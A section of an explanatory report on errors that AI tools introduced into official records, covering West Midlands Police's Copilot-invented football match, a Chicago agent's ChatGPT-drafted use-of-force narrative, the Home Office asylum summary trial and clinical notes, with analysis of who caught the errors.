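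The document they received stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. There was no such match. In January 2026 Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reported his preliminary findings to the home secretary. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) wrote that someone from the force had traced the match to a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Microsoft Copilot is a general assistant, separate from Dragon Copilot, the company's AI scribe.

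The police document isn't quite an AI-drafted record, because as far as anyone has established, Copilot supplied some of its facts and not its first draft. But people approved those facts much as they approve AI-drafted records. The officer in charge of tactics for the match prepared the document, apparently with approval from the most senior level of the force. The force had a checking process, but Cooke found that some of the document's contents had never gone through the intelligence unit, and that the officer responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it.

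The chief constable, Craig Guildford, then gave MPs two wrong explanations. On 1 December he said that the match had come from "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search had produced it. On 6 January he said that the force didn't use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. He soon wrote to correct this.

The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that he hadn't meant to mislead MPs. The evidence suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had initially told him about it. But the MPs criticised him for lacking curiosity, because they had asked him directly about AI in December and he had five weeks to find out. If the force had recorded the source of each claim, he could have answered quickly.

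The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in a document written after the group's decision. But it was still in the evidence when the group reconsidered the ban on 24 October. The chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight" the group might place on it.

AI may have had some influence earlier. On 10 October, six days before the decision, a police commander wrote to the group's chair about disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in 2024. The Home Affairs Committee learned that some of the questionable information in this letter also came from an AI search. The letter claimed that people had been thrown into a river and that the disorder targeted Muslim communities. In the later document, the force blamed Maccabi fans for throwing members of the public into the river. But Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors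 that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, and that members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in.

It isn't clear which claims about Amsterdam came from Copilot. Cooke also found that the officers who briefed the group on 16 October didn't repeat the letter's errors, although the commanders would have had those errors in mind when they recommended the ban. So the AI search could have affected the decision, but nobody has shown that it did.

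Cooke's main explanation was confirmation bias. He concluded that the force had formed a view of Maccabi's fans and then overstated the evidence that supported it. Some of the other errors had human sources. According to the document, 5,000 officers were deployed in Amsterdam, but Dutch police told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford called the figure a "professional assumption". The officer who spoke to the Dutch police had thrown away his handwritten notes, so nobody could establish what they had told him.

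The document therefore contained errors from both a chatbot and people, and the officers who approved it caught neither kind. An invented match between Maccabi and an English club would have looked unremarkable to someone who already expected trouble from the visitors.

The *Sunday Times* questioned the document in November, after Dutch police told the newspaper that they didn't recognise parts of it. The force has since blocked all access to Copilot, according to LBC. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member in connection with the ban. The investigation covers the planning for the match as a whole and is not a finding against any of them.

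### One sentence and several images

Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, came across an agent's use of ChatGPT while assessing whether to believe government witnesses. Journalists, protesters and clergy had sued over the force that federal agents used against them during an immigration operation in autumn 2025. In *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, Ellis (2025) explained why she had restricted that force. In a footnote, she cited body-camera video from 3 October in which an agent asks ChatGPT to compile a narrative for a report. The agent gave it several images and a brief sentence about the encounter.

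Ellis wrote that, to the extent agents wrote their use-of-force reports this way, the practice further undermined their credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". An Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2025) brought the two-sentence footnote to a wide audience.

The footnote is weaker evidence than it often seems. Ellis established that one agent had asked ChatGPT for a narrative, and suggested that the practice might explain a wider problem she had found by other means. She didn't quote what ChatGPT wrote, name the agent or identify a false detail in the resulting text.

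The wider problem was that the footage contradicted a series of reports. After a clash on 19 September, a report claimed that a crowd had thrown dangerous objects at agents "without provocation". In the video, agents fired tear gas and threw flashbang grenades at people standing in the street with signs, and someone threw a projectile back only afterwards. A report on 26 September described protesters as increasingly hostile, but in the video they were just standing at least 30 feet from the agents when the agents first used force.

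Her opinion doesn't connect ChatGPT to either report. But both disputes are about who did what first, and a sentence and a few images are especially poor evidence of that. A photograph of a canister in the street doesn't show whether it landed before or after somebody threw a bottle. A language model asked for a complete narrative has to put events in some order, and the most likely order in a typical use-of-force report is that the crowd turned violent and then the agents responded. A drafting tool such as Draft One at least starts from a recording of the encounter.

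People can also get the order of events wrong without software. Gregory Bovino, the senior Border Patrol commander, claimed that a rock hit him before he threw tear gas at protesters. He admitted under questioning that the rock came afterwards, and Ellis found that he had lied about it more than once. With witnesses like this, ChatGPT is one possible explanation for the inaccurate reports and hardly the most obvious one, so Ellis was right to say only that it "may" explain them.

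The case also shows how errors in a report can spread to other evidence. One border protection official gave the court a written declaration about protesters' behaviour. He had been in the field with agents in Chicago only four or five times, and he drew much of the declaration from use-of-force reports, along with some footage that he couldn't identify. Ellis refused to rely on his general claims because the footage undermined the reports. Without footage, the declaration and the reports would have seemed to support each other, although the declaration was largely a summary of the reports.

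Her findings now have little legal force. The plaintiffs asked to drop the case after the operation in Chicago ended, and three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit vacated her order in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2026). They considered the order far too broad. They also noted that the plaintiffs' withdrawal had prevented any appeal court from deciding whether she was entitled to disbelieve all the government's witnesses, and they warned later courts not to adopt her findings without more detailed analysis. Lawyers can still cite the episode as an example, but a judge in another case would have to examine the evidence afresh.

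### When a court reacts to the notice

In the Arizona drunk-driving case described earlier, the county court first doubted the arrest because of the trooper's AI-use notice. Ellis, by contrast, compared the reports with the footage first, and only then noted that ChatGPT might explain why they didn't match.

Ellis's approach is better for deciding whether a report is true because a conflict with the footage, unlike a notice, is evidence of an error. But a judge reviewing an arrest has very little time and usually no footage. If the notice doesn't indicate what the software contributed, the judge can only ignore it or distrust the whole report. The trooper was more candid than the Chicago agent, whose use of ChatGPT came to light only because a camera was running, and that candor hurt the prosecution's case.

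Neither ruling settles whether a defendant is entitled to the first draft, or whether a judge should keep an AI-drafted report from a jury.

### Asylum summaries that specialists removed

The UK Home Office tested its own language-model tool for summarising asylum interview transcripts before letting officials depend on it. The transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The official deciding the claim uses the summary as an aid and doesn't sign it as their own account. A false summary could still do harm, because asylum decisions often depend on whether a person's story is consistent. A summary that drops a date or merges two arrests can make a consistent story look unreliable.

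The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week trials between May and October 2024. Technical specialists read every summary before any official used it, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. The evaluation doesn't separate the two faults, so it's unclear how many summaries contained invented details.

Officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. That figure comes from officials' own logs and excludes the time specialists spent checking summaries for them. The Home Office would lose part of the saving if it kept the specialists, but without them officials would have to find the faulty 9% of summaries themselves.

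They would have had trouble doing so with the trial version, because the summaries didn't indicate where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left these references out to keep the pilot simple. Some officials said this reduced the time they saved, presumably because they had to search the transcript whenever they wanted to check something.

Six of the 26 officials (23%) who answered a survey after the first trial weren't fully confident in the summaries, even though specialists had already removed the faulty ones. But 77% of respondents found that the tool helped them understand a case quickly, and 65% wanted to keep using it.

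The tool had no visible effect on the quality of decisions, which is the most reassuring result. When reviewers checked a sample from each group, a similar proportion met the standard. But the officials had never seen the faulty summaries, so the trial couldn't show what happens when one reaches an official.

A small sample would probably have missed the harm anyway. Suppose 9% of summaries are faulty and one in five of those leads to a worse decision. Then 1.8% of decisions would be affected, and a random sample of 50 would have a 40% chance of containing none (0.982^50). Officials also told interviewers that the summaries hadn't influenced their decisions. Their testimony is honest, but it is weak evidence because people are seldom aware of such an influence.

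In April 2026 an MP asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate summaries away from caseworkers. The minister Alex Norris stressed that officials can't use the tool to decide a claim (Norris (2026), *Asylum*). The tool is designed that way, but his answer didn't address the question, because an official who decides a claim personally can still rely on a false impression. The Home Office had not yet put the tool into operational use, according to another ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*.

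*The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, an event notice from the London university SOAS, points out that asylum applicants aren't told when officials use these tools on their cases. Applicants are the people most likely to spot an error in a summary, but they can't ask to see one they don't know exists. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports on a legal opinion for the Open Rights Group, a campaigning organisation. The lawyers stress that the tool writes new text for officials to consider rather than merely indexing existing text. They believe that applicants could challenge decisions in which officials used it, though so far this is only a legal argument.

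Even so, the Home Office was the only organisation in this section that had specialists read the output before anyone acted on it, counted the failures and published the figure.

### How a patient might find out

Errors in clinical notes are harder to trace from the software to a harmed patient. People found most of the false details described earlier while testing the software, as in Ontario, or rating drafts for a study, as at UC Davis. In ordinary care, the patient may be the first to notice an error, though much depends on what type it is.

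A false diagnosis can have visible effects. One of the UC Davis drafts wrongly listed diabetes. If a doctor signs a note with that error, the patient may be invited to a screening appointment or get a puzzling question from a pharmacist, and a blood test can then show that the note is wrong. A missing symptom has no such visible effect, because the next clinician doesn't ask about it and the patient has no reason to suspect that the note is why.

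False statements about what a patient said or agreed to are even harder to correct. If a note falsely records that a patient declined a scan, no medical test can disprove it. A recording of the visit could, but many organisations delete recordings within weeks, and the patient may not read the note until the missed scan matters.

### Who found the errors

| Case | Software | What it worked from | Problem | Who approved the text | Who found or raised it |
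|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, 2023 | ChatGPT | Worker's prompt, probably with names and case details | Doll presented as a sign of good parenting | Team manager | Department lawyer |
| West Midlands, 2025 | Microsoft Copilot | A search | Invented football match | Senior officers | MPs questioned it, and a police interviewee gave inspectors the source |
| Chicago, 2025 | ChatGPT | One sentence and several images | No specific error identified | Not established | Judge, citing body-camera footage |
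| Home Office, 2024 | Purpose-built summary tool | Interview transcript | 9% of summaries inaccurate or incomplete | Nobody, since specialists removed them | Technical specialists |

In all three chatbot cases, someone who had neither written nor approved the text raised the problem. The lawyer in Victoria worked for the same department as the team that produced the report, but not on that team. With the purpose-built tools, people mostly found errors before anyone relied on them, as with the Heber City frog, the invented threats in the Australian test of Draft One and the false entries in Ontario's trial notes.

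When a signer catches an error, there is usually no inquiry and nobody outside hears about it, so the public cases don't show that signers never catch errors. Suppose software puts 100 false details into drafts, signers remove 80, and outsiders later notice one of the remaining 20. The only public case would be the one an outsider found, although signers caught 80 times as many, and 19 false details would remain in the files unnoticed.

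These cases also don't prove that purpose-built tools are safer, because chatbot text can be easier to recognise. The lawyer in Victoria became suspicious partly because the report didn't sound like a child protection report. Draft One is designed to sound like a police officer, and experienced supervisors in the study by Adams and colleagues couldn't pick out its reports. An error in such a report could pass through a plea bargain without anyone suspecting that software had introduced it.

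But there are good reasons to expect more trouble from chatbots. Unlike Draft One, ChatGPT doesn't require users to fill in blanks where information is missing, and the Chicago agent gave it almost no information. A chatbot account also leaves the employer without a usable log, as the department in Victoria found. And people who use a tool without permission have a reason to keep quiet about it, which may be why West Midlands Police took so long to give MPs a correct answer.

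State laws on AI-drafted police reports would do little to help trace a narrative like the Chicago agent's. California's law doesn't seem to cover text from a general chatbot. Utah's does, but it doesn't require agencies to keep the officer's prompt.

Victoria's regulator and West Midlands Police both responded by blocking chatbots on work systems. This stops casual use and makes the rule clear, but staff can still use a personal phone. If they turned to ChatGPT because they had too much to write, some will keep looking for a way round the block, and their employer will then have even less of a record of their chatbot use.

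The errors outsiders found were ones they could check. The lawyer in Victoria could compare two passages of the same report, anyone could look up whether Maccabi had played West Ham, and Ellis had hours of video. None of these checks would have caught a false sentence about what a parent said during a home visit with no recording and only one official in the room.
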